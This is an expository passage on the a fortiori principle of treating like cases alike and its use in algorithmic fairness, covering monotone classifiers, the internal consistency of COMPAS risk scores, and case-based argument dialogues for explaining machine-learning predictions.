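1. Courts should treat like cases alike.
2. Someone whose case is at least as good as another's on every relevant count should fare at least as well.
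3. A system that breaks the a fortiori rule therefore wrongs someone.

The second claim goes further than the first because the two defendants differ. But the only difference favours the one in detention, so it cannot justify the worse outcome. Researchers have also applied this argument to computer programs that help decide on loans, bail and university places.

### Versions in machine learning

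Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, start from two complaints that a rejected applicant might make. Class resentment is the complaint that the applicant would have done better with the same qualifications but a different race or gender. Score resentment is the complaint that the applicant would have done better with worse qualifications, such as a lower test score. A program is monotonically fair if nobody could truthfully make either complaint. A program meets this standard if it ignores protected traits such as race and gender and never lowers the score when a qualification improves.

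Trying to reduce gaps between groups can cause score resentment. In a simulation, majority and minority applicants were equally qualified on average, but the majority's qualifications varied more, so most of the best applicants came from the majority. A program trained only to pick the best applicants gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. Penalising this gap reduced the ratio to 1.13, but applicants with a qualification between 0.9 and 4.0 then had a worse chance than less-qualified applicants at 0.9. A monotone program had a ratio of 1.11 without this reversal.

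Cole and Williamson then trained neural networks on real records of law students, criminal defendants and German borrowers. For a given gap between groups, the monotone networks were about as accurate as the others or slightly less accurate. When they trained an unconstrained network to treat male and female law applicants equally, many applicants could have improved their chances by reporting a lower admission test score. Women in the data tended to have higher grades but lower test scores, so the network had closed the gap by favouring low scores among applicants with high grades.

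Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, treat the same requirement as a duty. Most fairness measures compare results across groups, whereas a duty such as "do not penalise good attributes" concerns how a program treats each person. Programs trained in the ordinary way often violate such duties. When Wang and Gupta trained a neural network to predict who would pass the American bar exam, it ranked some applicants with a grade average of 2.7 above applicants with 3.5 and the same test score. Another program rated credit card customers five or six months behind on payments as safer than customers two or three months behind, because the data contained few customers with long delays.

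The duty cost little accuracy in their tests, which used the same type of model with and without the constraint:

| Prediction | Features | Unconstrained | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit card default | 2 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit card default | 24 | 82.02% | 80.86% |

Wang and Gupta attribute the drop in the last row to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed.

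Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, compare candidates by how likely they are to be qualified, instead of by their features. A screening program estimates this probability and shortlists everyone above a threshold. Its estimates can be right overall and still put the members of each group in the wrong order, as in this invented example:

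| Estimate | Qualified in group 1 | Qualified in group 2 | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 27 of 90 (30%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 36 of 100 |
| 74% | 2 of 10 (20%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 74 of 100 |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the program rejects the candidates in the first row, although in both groups they are qualified more often than the candidates it shortlists. Okati and colleagues call a program within-group monotone if, in every group, candidates with higher estimates are qualified at least as often as those with lower ones. A program that fails this test can be repaired by merging some of its estimates, for example by giving all 200 candidates above an estimate of 55 per cent. Finding the repair that keeps the most distinct estimates is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. But if only neighbouring estimates may be merged, an algorithm by Okati and colleagues finds the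 best repair quickly.

They tested this on American census records of about 3.2 million people, using employment as a stand-in for being qualified. With 15 distinct estimates, more than 30 per cent of non-citizens were at risk of losing out to a less qualified non-citizen, but almost nobody born in the United States faced the equivalent risk. The repair made shortlists only slightly longer. Checking this kind of fairness requires data on who turned out to be qualified, which a list of factors and past decisions does not contain.

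### Directions instead of distances

An older idea, individual fairness, requires similar outcomes for similar people. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it formally in 2012. If *f*(*u*) is the score that a program gives to person *u*, then for any two people *u* and *v*,

|*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*),

where *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how different the two people are in respects that matter for the decision.

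*D* is hard to find. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks this has arguably held back the practical use of individual fairness. Some researchers try to learn the measure from data or from a panel of experts. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, builds on work in which no one writes the measure down. Instead, human auditors look at pairs of decisions and object to those that seem unfair.

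The a fortiori rule needs only the direction of each factor, so it is easier to apply than individual fairness, but it detects different faults. Suppose a program gives the defendant in {T, J, P} a 60 per cent chance of release and the one in {T, J, A, P} a 59 per cent chance. Individual fairness probably allows such a small difference, but the a fortiori rule forbids it. If the chances were 10 and 95 per cent, the a fortiori rule would be satisfied, although a good attendance record hardly seems to justify so large a gap.

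The rule also does not rank most pairs of people against each other. The 32 bail situations form 496 pairs. In 211 of them, one situation is at least as strong for release as the other, and in the other 285 neither is. With CATO's 26 factors, about one pair in 900 is comparable. Real cases resemble each other more than random combinations do, so the share could be much higher in practice. A court may release the defendant in {T, P} and detain the one in {J, P}. The second defendant cannot use the rule to object, even if most people would think the two cases about equally strong.

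One could extend the rule by ranking some factors. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes pairwise monotonicity, a requirement from credit scoring that applies when one feature matters more than another. Under this requirement, if everyone agreed that community ties matter more than a steady job, a court that released the defendant in {J, P} would also have to release the one in {T, P}. But someone would have to supply the ranking, and the main attraction of the result model was that it avoided such judgements of weight.

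### What makes cases alike

The maxim that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls it almost empty, because any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. It has content only once someone decides which respects matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows that the maxim does little to settle the dispute over COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. One side can argue that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, and the other that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score. Both are ways of treating like cases alike, and an imperfect program usually cannot satisfy both when groups reoffend at different rates.

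In the models of precedent, the list of factors determines this, so the first premise is only as reliable as the list. If the list leaves out illness, for example, the rule will treat a sick defendant and a healthy one as alike.

Schauer argues that this is what precedent is for. He says a court that follows a precedent usually treats different cases as alike, sometimes even when they differ in relevant ways. For example, Justice Potter Stewart dissented when the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, but later accepted that decision as a reason to strike down a ban on abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. Contraception and abortion are plainly different. Schauer thinks overlooking such differences can be worthwhile because it makes the law more stable and predictable, and lets judges who disagree produce a coherent body of decisions.

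Under the result model, a precedent forces an outcome only when all the listed differences between the cases favour the side that won the precedent, so only unlisted differences are disregarded. Under the reason model, some listed differences can be disregarded too. For example, it requires release in {T, P} because of a precedent in which the defendant also had a job. Prosecutors could object that the new case for release is weaker, so the claim that a stronger case should fare at least as well does not by itself support the reason model.

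### Protected traits as factors

Van Woerkom's example about the risk of reoffending treats being male as a factor for high risk. Programs trained on data often do the same. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) gives sets of rules learned from COMPAS data by a program designed to limit unfairness. Under one set, a man aged 21 or 22 with three or fewer prior offences counts as likely to reoffend, but a woman of the same age with the same record does not.

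Suppose that the bail list includes M, "the defendant is male", as a factor for detention. The result model then treats a man and a woman who are otherwise identical as follows:

| Precedent | New defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| woman released | man | open |
| man released | woman | release forced |
| woman detained | man | detention forced |
| man detained | woman | open |

Decisions to detain women count against men, but men can never benefit from decisions to release women. A court could release every woman and detain every man without breaking the a fortiori rule. Such a court would cause no score resentment, because being male counts as a weakness on its list. It would cause class resentment, which Cole and Williamson rule out with a separate condition.

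Whether courts may use gender in this way is a legal and moral question that the rule cannot settle. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant complained that COMPAS had taken his gender into account. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) explains that the court accepted the use of gender because men and women have historically reoffended at different rates. Including gender may also be fairer. If men reoffend more often than women with the same record, a program that ignores gender will overestimate the risk for women. According to research cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), COMPAS puts too many women in its high-risk groups even though it partly accounts for gender.

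Removing a protected trait from the list does not remove its influence. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the example of prior arrests, which depend partly on racial profiling by the police. If the police stop one group more often, more of its members will have an arrest on record, and the a fortiori rule will treat their cases as weaker.

A trait can also be hidden in a combination of other facts. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine an adoption agency that records whether a child is of the same race as each parent, and whether the parents are of the same race as each other. The agency approves an adoption in two situations:

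- The child is of the same race as both parents.
- The child is of the same race as neither parent, and the parents are of the same race as each other.

In the first situation the parents must also be the same race as each other, so the agency in fact approves all same-race couples and rejects all mixed-race ones. Someone who saw only an approval of the first kind would think it depended on the match between child and parents. Cooper and Bousdira propose calling a decision fair if at least one minimal explanation of it contains no protected trait, after allowing for such logical links between the facts.

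Changing the protected trait and checking whether the outcome changes is not enough to detect discrimination. Suppose only women may take three months of parental leave, and an employer refuses a bonus to a woman who has taken it. No man could have the same record, so nobody can show that a man would have received the bonus.

The directions of factors raise similar questions. Wang and Gupta want programs to favour the less fortunate, so in one experiment a school's poverty could only help its requests for funding. In the bail example, a steady job favours release, which puts unemployed defendants at a disadvantage. Both systems obey the a fortiori rule, but only the first favours poorer people. A direction can also correct a bias in past decisions. In Wang and Gupta's invented hiring data, employers marked down the most experienced candidates because of their age. A program that may count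 experience only in a candidate's favour cannot learn this bias.

### Differences between groups

A system can obey the rule without using any protected trait and still treat groups very differently. If a court releases everyone with community ties and nobody else, and 80 per cent of one group but only 40 per cent of another have such ties, its release rates will be 80 and 40 per cent, even though nobody in either group is detained while someone with a weaker case for release goes free.

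Wang and Gupta prove a limit on such gaps. Suppose that a program never gives a member of group 2 a lower score than a member of group 1 with the same features, and that no score is negative. Let *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₂(*x*) be the shares of each group that have features *x*, and let *C* be the largest value of *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₂(*x*). Then the average score in group 1 is at most *C* times the average in group 2:

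1. The average in group 1 is the sum of *p*₁(*x*)*f*(*x*, 1) over all *x*. Since *f*(*x*, 1) ≤ *f*(*x*, 2), this is at most the sum of *p*₁(*x*)*f*(*x*, 2).
2. Since *p*₁(*x*) ≤ *C* · *p*₂(*x*), that sum is at most *C* times the sum of *p*₂(*x*)*f*(*x*, 2), which is the average in group 2.

In the bail example *C* is 2, so the gap is as large as the limit allows. The limit is useful only if the groups have similar features. The converse does not hold, because a program can give both groups the same average score and still break monotonicity by any amount.

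In practice, the constraint may narrow gaps between richer and poorer schools. Wang and Gupta trained programs on 619,327 requests that teachers had posted on a donation website, and required that a request's score never fall because the school was poorer or the number of pupils larger. With 28 features, the largest advantage of a richer group of schools over a poorer one fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, and the program ranked requests as well as before. However, these gaps were already small, and the constraint was designed to favour the poorer group.

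### Repeating a mistake

When followed strictly, the a fortiori rule extends mistaken decisions to later cases, and the worst mistakes affect the most cases. Detaining the defendant in {P, V}, who has a conviction, a second charge and nothing in their favour, forces detention only in identical cases, but detaining the defendant in {T, J, A}, who has everything in their favour and nothing against them, forces detention in all 32 situations. An absurdly lenient decision has the same effect in favour of release. Higher courts can overrule such decisions, but software that compares new cases with a stored record will keep applying them until someone removes them from the record. A method that counts precedents on each side, such as Canavotto's proposal for comparing decisions, could make the problem worse, because each repetition of a mistake would count as further support for it.

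One reply is that consistency matters even if the earlier decision was wrong. This cannot be true without limits. If a court has executed one innocent person, fairness gives it no reason at all to execute another. Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, therefore defends a weaker principle, under which fairness favours treating like cases alike only if that means treating them correctly. It may seem useless for deciding whether to follow a precedent that a court believes to be wrong. But the court could be mistaken about that. Let *p* be the probability that the earlier decision was correct, and *q* the probability that the current court's own view is correct. If *C* is the value of deciding correctly and *F* the additional value of deciding fairly, the court should follow the precedent when

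*p*(*C* + *F*) > *qC*.

Perry argues that a court is usually about as likely to be right now as it was a few years ago, so *p* and *q* are equal and any positive *F* is enough. Even if *q* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.4, the court should follow the precedent if fairness matters more than half as much as correctness. Perry also argues that people who doubt the weaker principle should accept the conclusion, since even a tiny chance that the principle is true favours following the precedent when *p* and *q* are equal. This works only if they are almost exactly equal. Someone who gives the principle a one in a thousand chance should depart from the precedent if the current court is even very slightly more likely to be right.

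Perry's argument concerns cases that a court cannot distinguish from the precedent, but it extends to cases where the same outcome has stronger support. If release was correct in {T, J, P}, it is also correct in {T, J, A, P}, so following the precedent is at least as likely to give the right answer in the stronger case.

The weaker principle also changes the conclusion of the original argument. The detained defendant in {T, J, A, P} can complain of unfairness only if the court was right to release the one in {T, J, P}. If both should have been detained, the mistake was the release. When a system breaks the a fortiori rule, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, provided that each case has one right answer and the directions are correct. But the wrong decision may be the more favorable one.

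Sometimes two decisions conflict and neither is wrong. Suppose a school with ten places admits ten applicants one year, and the next year receives twenty applications, all stronger than any of the first ten. It must reject ten of them. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) contains a proof that no rule can always fill a fixed number of places and also keep accepting everyone it accepted before as the pool of applicants grows. The a fortiori rule is therefore better suited to decisions like bail, where releasing one defendant does not normally use up another's place.

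The condition that the earlier and later decision-makers are equally reliable matters most for records of officials' decisions. Perry has proposed a similar rule for government bodies, under which an official could not lawfully depart from another's earlier decision in a like case unless the later official was more likely to be right. A reviewer who has better evidence, or who knows that the earlier officials were prejudiced, could therefore depart from their decisions. A program that learned from those decisions would have no such knowledge, and its agreement with them would not make a decision fairer.

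*Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (Marmor, 2004) considers decisions in which the reasons allow more than one answer. Suppose that any sentence between 8 and 12 years would be appropriate for a certain armed robbery, and that one robber receives 10. Marmor asks whether a later court must give 10 years in an identical case. Doing so would reassure people that judges are not biased and make sentences more predictable. He finds both arguments fairly weak. Published reasons and appeals probably protect people from bias more effectively, and a prejudiced judge can almost always find some difference between two cases. People need to predict their taxes to plan, but robbers have no similar claim to know their exact sentence in advance. Allowing different decisions also lets courts find out which work better.

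His argument concerns identical cases, where there is no reason to treat either robber better. Suppose instead that the second robber did less harm and still received 12 years. Both sentences are within the appropriate range, but the only difference between the robbers favoured a shorter sentence for the second. That robber has a stronger complaint than someone who received 12 years in an identical case, even if no court was obliged to choose any particular number.

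## Measuring whether a system's decisions are consistent

The a fortiori rule can also test whether the past decisions of a court or a program are consistent. The consistency percentage is the share of decisions in a record for which no other decision forces the opposite outcome. The test requires only the facts and outcome of each case and the direction of each feature, so outsiders can apply it to software whose workings are secret.

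### How one decision can contradict many

Suppose a program rates people's risk of reoffending as high or low using their age and number of earlier offences. Youth and earlier offences both favour a high rating.

| Person | Age | Earlier offences | Rating | In conflict once Person 9 joins | In conflict once Person 10 joins too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 4 | high | no | yes |
| 2 | 25 | 6 | high | no | yes |
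| 3 | 28 | 3 | high | no | yes |
| 4 | 35 | 5 | high | no | yes |
| 5 | 33 | 1 | low | yes | yes |
| 6 | 38 | 2 | low | yes | yes |
| 7 | 47 | 3 | low | yes | yes |
| 8 | 55 | 1 | low | no | no |
| 9 | 50 | 0 | high | yes | yes |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | low | | yes |

The first eight ratings agree with one another. Person 9, who is 50 and has no offences, then gets a high rating. Persons 5, 6 and 7 are younger and have more offences, so they should have high ratings too. Their low ratings conflict with Person 9's, and the consistency percentage drops from 100 to 56. Person 10, who is 20 and has nine offences, gets a low rating. This conflicts with every high rating in the table, and the percentage drops to 10.

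Removing two decisions would restore full consistency, so the percentage reflects how many decisions are in conflict, not how many are mistaken. It also tends to fall as an erratic system's record grows, because a new decision can create conflicts but can't remove existing ones.

Van Woerkom, Davide Grossi, Prakken and Verheij call a precedent a landmark if the rest of the record does not force its outcome. Lawyers use the word for important rulings, but a landmark in this sense may be a mistake. The landmarks together force everything that the full record forces. If a precedent is not a landmark, some other precedent had the same outcome with a weaker case. Because the record is finite, repeatedly moving to a weaker precedent must end at a landmark, which forces whatever the stronger precedents force. In the table, Persons 9 and 10 are the only landmarks.

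To compute these results, the four researchers wrote a Python program around Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. The program turns each precedent into a condition, such as "aged 28 or less, with at least three offences" for Person 3. Joining the conditions from all high ratings with "or" gives a formula that is true of exactly the people whom the record forces into the high group, and the low ratings give a second formula. The record is inconsistent if Z3 finds values that satisfy both formulas, and it leaves some case open if Z3 finds values that satisfy neither. Comparing decisions in pairs would also reveal the conflicts, but the solver can answer questions about every possible person, not only those on record. The largest formula had about 1.2 million parts.

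The program also has to find the direction of each feature. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight for predicting the outcome, and takes the direction from the sign of the weight. An older method uses the correlation between each individual feature and the outcome.

### People whom COMPAS had scored

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. The program works from questionnaires about people's offences, work, education and other matters, and its exact formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and alleged in 2016 that the program was racially biased. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* describes the dispute that followed, in which ProPublica wanted error rates to be equal across racial groups and the company wanted a score to mean the same thing in each group.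 Both standards compare groups, so a program could meet either one and still fail the consistency test, which compares individuals.

Van Woerkom's first study used ProPublica's data but did not test COMPAS. The outcome was whether a person reoffended within two years. The features favouring reoffending were lower age, being male, a felony charge, more days in jail, more days in custody and more prior offences. After he removed duplicates, the data covered 5,873 people.

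Only 473 of them, or 8.1 per cent, were consistent. There were 88 landmarks, and two of them caused much of the conflict:

- A 23-year-old man with a felony charge, 11 earlier offences and 70 days in jail did not reoffend. He contradicts 1,765 of the 3,014 people who did.
- A 49-year-old woman with a lesser charge, no earlier offences and no days in jail did reoffend. She contradicts 2,296 of the 2,859 people who did not.

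This does not show that anyone treated these people unfairly, because nobody decided whether they would reoffend. The woman's offence set no precedent for other people. When age and earlier offences were the only features, 1,342 distinct records remained and consistency was 4.2 per cent.

To check this explanation, van Woerkom kept the two features and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule that the program CORELS had learned from the data. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The new record, with 907 entries and six landmarks, was fully consistent. Z3 also proved that the record forces a prediction of no reoffending in exactly the cases where the rule predicts it.

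### Records made by known rules

Other tests also used records that researchers had generated from a known rule, so that they could trace the source of any conflict.

| Record | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, six features | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, age and earlier offences | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% |
| CORELS rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
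| Welfare, all features, directions from correlation | 99,988 | 634 | 71.1% |
| Welfare, all features, directions from regression | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |

The tort record covers all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features that determine whether someone must pay for damage under Dutch law. All the conflicts come from one feature, the violation of a statutory duty. A violation can make an act unlawful, which helps the injured person, but the claim fails if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. The reported figure is based on counting a violation against the claim, which puts 14 situations in conflict. Counting it in favour would put 70 in conflict and reduce consistency to 93.2 per cent.

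The welfare data concern an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient, and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance alone favours neither granting nor refusing the benefit. Correlation gave distance a tiny positive weight and regression a tiny negative one, and this difference alone changed the result from 71.1 to 48.5 per cent.

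In a version with only four features (age, sex, distance and type of patient), a single refusal contradicted every application that the rule had granted. Van Woerkom then removed sex, distance and type of patient from the full record because he considered them to have no fixed direction. The remaining 96,348 cases were fully consistent. He could probably have kept sex as a feature, since the rule set the pension age at 60 for women and 65 for men, so being a woman never hurt an applicant.

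Liu and colleagues proved that a record is consistent if some monotone rule reproduces its outcomes. Van Woerkom's description of consistency as a measure of how well a straight line can separate the two outcomes is therefore too narrow. The CORELS record is fully consistent, but no weighted sum of age and offences can reproduce its rule. The rule predicts reoffending for a 20-year-old with no offences but not for a 21-year-old with one, so one year would have to count for more than one offence. It also predicts reoffending for a 75-year-old with five offences but not for a 24-year-old with three, so two offences would have to count for more than 51 years. The model thus suits records in which a higher value of a given feature always favours the same outcome and a person or rule decided the outcomes.

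A high consistency percentage can also mean very little. On an invented record of 7,010 telephone customers, some of whom cancelled their contracts, consistency was 59.2 per cent when the directions came from correlation and 95.6 per cent when they came from regression. Van Woerkom takes the increase as a sign that regression finds better directions. But the number of landmarks also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009, so about 5,700 of the decisions were consistent only because no other customer's record forced either outcome.

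### The scores that COMPAS gave

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues later studied COMPAS itself in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024). They note that researchers generally regard ProPublica's original analysis as flawed, although its data remain in wide use. Because COMPAS gives graded scores, they used the model in which precedents set upper and lower limits on a score. A person's score is inconsistent if it is lower than the score of someone who has no more risk on any feature, or higher than the score of someone who has no less risk on any feature.

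COMPAS gives each person three scores, for the risk of failing to appear in court, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently. Each score comes in three forms. The raw score can be any number, even a negative one. The decile, from 1 to 10, ranks the raw score against those of a norm group, a sample of people chosen for comparison. The label is low, medium or high.

The study began with 11,671 records and five features: age, age at first arrest, sex, number of earlier offences and whether the person had a partner. The researchers tested every score in every form, with directions set by hand, by regression or by correlation. All 27 percentages lay between 0 and 14. The labels were usually the most consistent, because two scores that differ slightly often share a label.

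The low figures were surprising because the developers had said that the scores came largely from regression models. The researchers attribute the low figures to features missing from the data. For example, a 30-year-old with one offence might score 5 and a 25-year-old with two offences only 4, which looks like a conflict. If the first person has a serious drug problem and the second does not, the conflict disappears. The general score uses a measure of drug problems that ProPublica never received.

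Their second analysis avoided most of this difficulty. COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, which depends mainly on the risk scores, and those are in the data. On about 12,000 records, they found the following consistency percentages:

| Directions set by | Raw scores | Deciles | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand | 84% | 100% | 72% |
| correlation | 84% | 100% | 72% |
| regression | 82% | 22% | 0% |

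The researchers had set the directions by hand, assuming that a higher risk score always favours more supervision, which is hard to dispute. The regression must have reversed at least one of these directions, perhaps because the three scores overlap so much that it could not separate their effects. As a result, the same recommendations appeared to be 22 per cent consistent instead of 100.

Consistency rose from 84 per cent on raw scores to 100 per cent on deciles, which led to the third finding. One man had a raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending and was in decile 7, while another had a raw score of 0.11 and was in decile 8. The second man's raw scores were lower on all three scales, yet he received supervision level 4 and the first man level 3. These decisions conflict when the men are compared by raw score, but not by decile.

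The researchers then checked the conversion of raw scores to deciles for everyone. The cut-off points in the company's guide reproduced only 2 per cent of the deciles for failing to appear, 6 per cent for general reoffending and 28 per cent for violent reoffending. They also treated each conversion as a case base, in which a higher raw score should never give a lower decile. On this test, consistency was 100 per cent for the violent scores, 47 per cent for failing to appear and 23 per cent for the general scores. They called this an error in the dataset and suggested several possible causes, including changes to the scales over the years and mixed-up records.

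### Weighted sums and bands

In his 2025 thesis, van Woerkom proves two results that show what these percentages should have been. The first concerns generalised linear models, a family of statistical models that includes logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score that never falls as the sum rises. Its scores are fully consistent if the directions match the signs of the weights, because a person with at least as much risk as another on every feature then has at least as high a sum and score.

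Full consistency does not prove that a score comes from a weighted sum, because other monotone formulas are fully consistent too. But inconsistency can rule out a weighted sum, provided that one has all the features and the right directions. This matters because how COMPAS works is disputed. Equivant's guide describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five quantities. Rudin and colleagues, who analysed the data, think the scores depend nonlinearly on age. Equivant denies this, and Rudin and colleagues have replied that the program may transform age before adding it to the sum.

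Van Woerkom repeated the test on a fuller dataset that Rudin and colleagues had assembled, with nine features for general reoffending, 13 for violent reoffending and eight for failing to appear. All three raw scores were 0 per cent consistent. A nonlinear effect of age would not explain this on its own, because the scores would remain consistent as long as the program never gave a higher score for being older.

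He also shows that grouping the inputs into bands can lower consistency but never raise it. If one person's raw scores are at least as high as another's, their bands are too, so every conflict between raw scores remains. Banding can also create conflicts. Suppose one person has the higher score for general reoffending and another the higher score for violent reoffending. Neither outranks the other, so they can receive different levels of supervision without conflict. If both then fall into the same bands on every scale, their inputs become identical and the different levels of supervision conflict. This probably explains the drop from 100 per cent on deciles to 72 per cent on labels.

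The rise from raw scores to deciles (from 81 to 100 per cent in his new calculation) should therefore be impossible. Van Woerkom, who earlier called it an error, now concludes that COMPAS used several norm groups. To reconstruct them, he linked each pair of people whose conversions contradict each other, then used an algorithm to sort people into groups that contain no linked pairs. The scores for general reoffending and for failing to appear each needed three groups, and those for violent reoffending needed one.

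For general reoffending, the groups had 5,230, 4,440 and 2,840 members, and the two smaller ones were more than 99.5 per cent male. The algorithm had no information about sex, so van Woerkom thinks the company used separate norms for men. Sex cannot be the whole explanation, because the two men with raw scores of 0.14 and 0.11 must belong to different groups. A raw score of 0.11 meant decile 8 in one group and decile 7 in another. Many studies, including ProPublica's, have compared deciles as if they were on one scale.

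### What a low percentage can mean

A low percentage may result from unfair decisions, missing features, wrong directions or noise. Directions are the easiest of these to check, because one can repeat the test with different directions. Changing the directions made a large difference for the welfare record and the supervision levels. For the COMPAS risk scores, all three methods gave 14 percent or less, so wrong directions are unlikely to be the main cause. Most of the features concern criminal history, where the direction is hardly in doubt.

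Noise is the obvious explanation when the record contains events instead of decisions, as in the first COMPAS study. It may also affect decisions, for example if someone entered the wrong number of offences. Rudin and colleagues found many people in the COMPAS data with long criminal records and low scores. Van Woerkom suspects that some of these cases are landmarks, which would explain part of the inconsistency in the scores. It is unknown whether the cases result from wrong data, missing features or the program itself. The test also counts a reversal of 0.01 points the same as one of several points. But even the labels were at most 14 per cent consistent, so tiny differences are unlikely to explain most of the conflicts.

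Van Woerkom considers missing features the most likely cause of the low scores. They can only make a system look less consistent than it is, because one decision contradicts another only if the comparison goes the same way on every feature. Adding a feature may therefore remove a conflict but cannot create one. The fuller dataset should have helped, yet the raw scores were still 0 per cent. The features that remain missing may matter a lot, but nobody can confirm this without the company's data.

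The explanation is also too easy to give, because a company could always answer a bad result by referring to secret inputs. Even adding two meaningless features would make any record fully consistent. For example, if a person's file number counted once as a reason for a high score and once as a reason for a low one, no two people could be compared. The company's answer is useful only if someone else can repeat the test with the secret inputs.

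A perfect consistency score does not show that a system is fair, because the a fortiori rule does not limit how much weight sex can have. As an illustration, Van Woerkom fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS data. The model is fully consistent, but it gives being male the same weight as five earlier offences.

The test's results were clearest for the conversion from raw scores to deciles. The conversion had only one input, the direction of its effect was beyond dispute, and no chance was involved, so the only innocent explanation for a low percentage was a mixture of scales. Even then, the percentage only showed that something was wrong. The researchers found the cause by examining two men's records and then reconstructing the norm groups. An agency that uses such a program could do the same for its risk scores, since it has the questionnaire answers and can look up the files of any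 two people whose scores conflict.

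## Explaining and advising decisions with past cases

Comparing cases can be used to test a whole record of decisions. It can also help with a single decision, by justifying a prediction a program has already made or by advising a person who has yet to decide.

### Justifying a prediction through a dialogue

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, developed a way to justify the predictions of machine-learning programs that are secret or too complex to follow. Later papers call it AF-CBA, for "a fortiori case-based argumentation". It needs the program's training data, the direction of each feature and the prediction itself, but no access to the program's workings. It treats the training examples as precedents and justifies the prediction through an argument between a proponent, who defends it, and an opponent.

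In an example adapted from van Woerkom, a program rates a 50-year-old man with five earlier offences as a high risk. Youth and earlier offences again favour a high rating, and no precedent forces either rating. The dialogue runs as follows:

1. The proponent cites a 45-year-old man with four offences and a high rating.
2. The opponent points out that the new man is five years older, which favours a low rating.
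3. The proponent answers that his fifth offence compensates for his age.
4. The opponent cites a 48-year-old man with four offences and a low rating.
5. The proponent answers that, given the compensation, the first precedent no longer differs from the new case in any way that matters, so it defeats the counterexample.

The opponent has no reply left, and the proponent wins.

The last step relies on changing the precedent. In van Woerkom's definition, the proponent replaces the precedent's age with the new man's, which produces an imaginary 50-year-old with four offences and a high rating. That decision would force a high rating for the new man, but it contradicts the record, because the low rating of the 48-year-old forces a low rating for anyone older with four offences. Prakken and Ratsma's version for yes-or-no factors also copies the compensating factors into the precedent. Doing the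 same here would give a 50-year-old with five offences, which would not contradict the record, but it is the case to be explained. The useful part of the dialogue is therefore the assumption in step 3 that a fifth offence outweighs five years of age, which a user can accept or reject.

With yes-or-no factors, the proponent has more specific replies, mostly taken from CATO. Suppose a plaintiff once won a trade secret case because the defendant had deceived the plaintiff. In a new case, the defendant bribed an employee instead. The opponent can object that the new case involved no deception. The proponent can reply that bribery takes its place, since both are improper ways to get a secret.

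The proponent may also reply that a difference does not matter, without naming anything that compensates for it. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can therefore defend any prediction that has a precedent to cite, if the method's settings allow a reply to every objection. This holds even if the precedents force the opposite outcome. A successful defence is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right, and users have to look at what the proponent needed to assume.

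### Tests on three datasets

Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on records of mushrooms (edible or poisonous), telephone customers (stayed or cancelled) and applicants to a master's programme (admitted or refused). They treated each record in turn as the new case to explain and the rest as possible precedents. A "best" precedent has the same outcome as the new case and a minimal set of differences that weaken the new case.

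| Dataset | Records | Best precedents per case | Cases whose outcome a precedent forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 82 | 99.8% |
| Telephone customers | 7,032 | 77 | 91.5% |
| Applicants | 500 | 106 | 92.0% |

With so many best precedents, the choice of one is arbitrary. The last column shows that the opponent could seldom point to a difference, so the compensation part of the method was rarely needed. It was needed more often with samples of 500 mushrooms and 500 customers, where precedents forced 77 and 62 per cent of the outcomes respectively.

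The researchers also trained classifiers to see whether wrong predictions were harder to justify. Among the applicants, a precedent forced the predicted outcome for 95 per cent of correct predictions and 69 per cent of incorrect ones. Among all the telephone customers, the figures were 97 and 94 per cent. The telephone data are so inconsistent that precedents can be found for almost any prediction, so a user who sees one learns little about whether the prediction is correct.

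A warning about conflicting precedents might be more useful. On the telephone data, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.89 for customers whose records were consistent with the rest and 0.72 for the others.

### Which cases to cite and what can compensate

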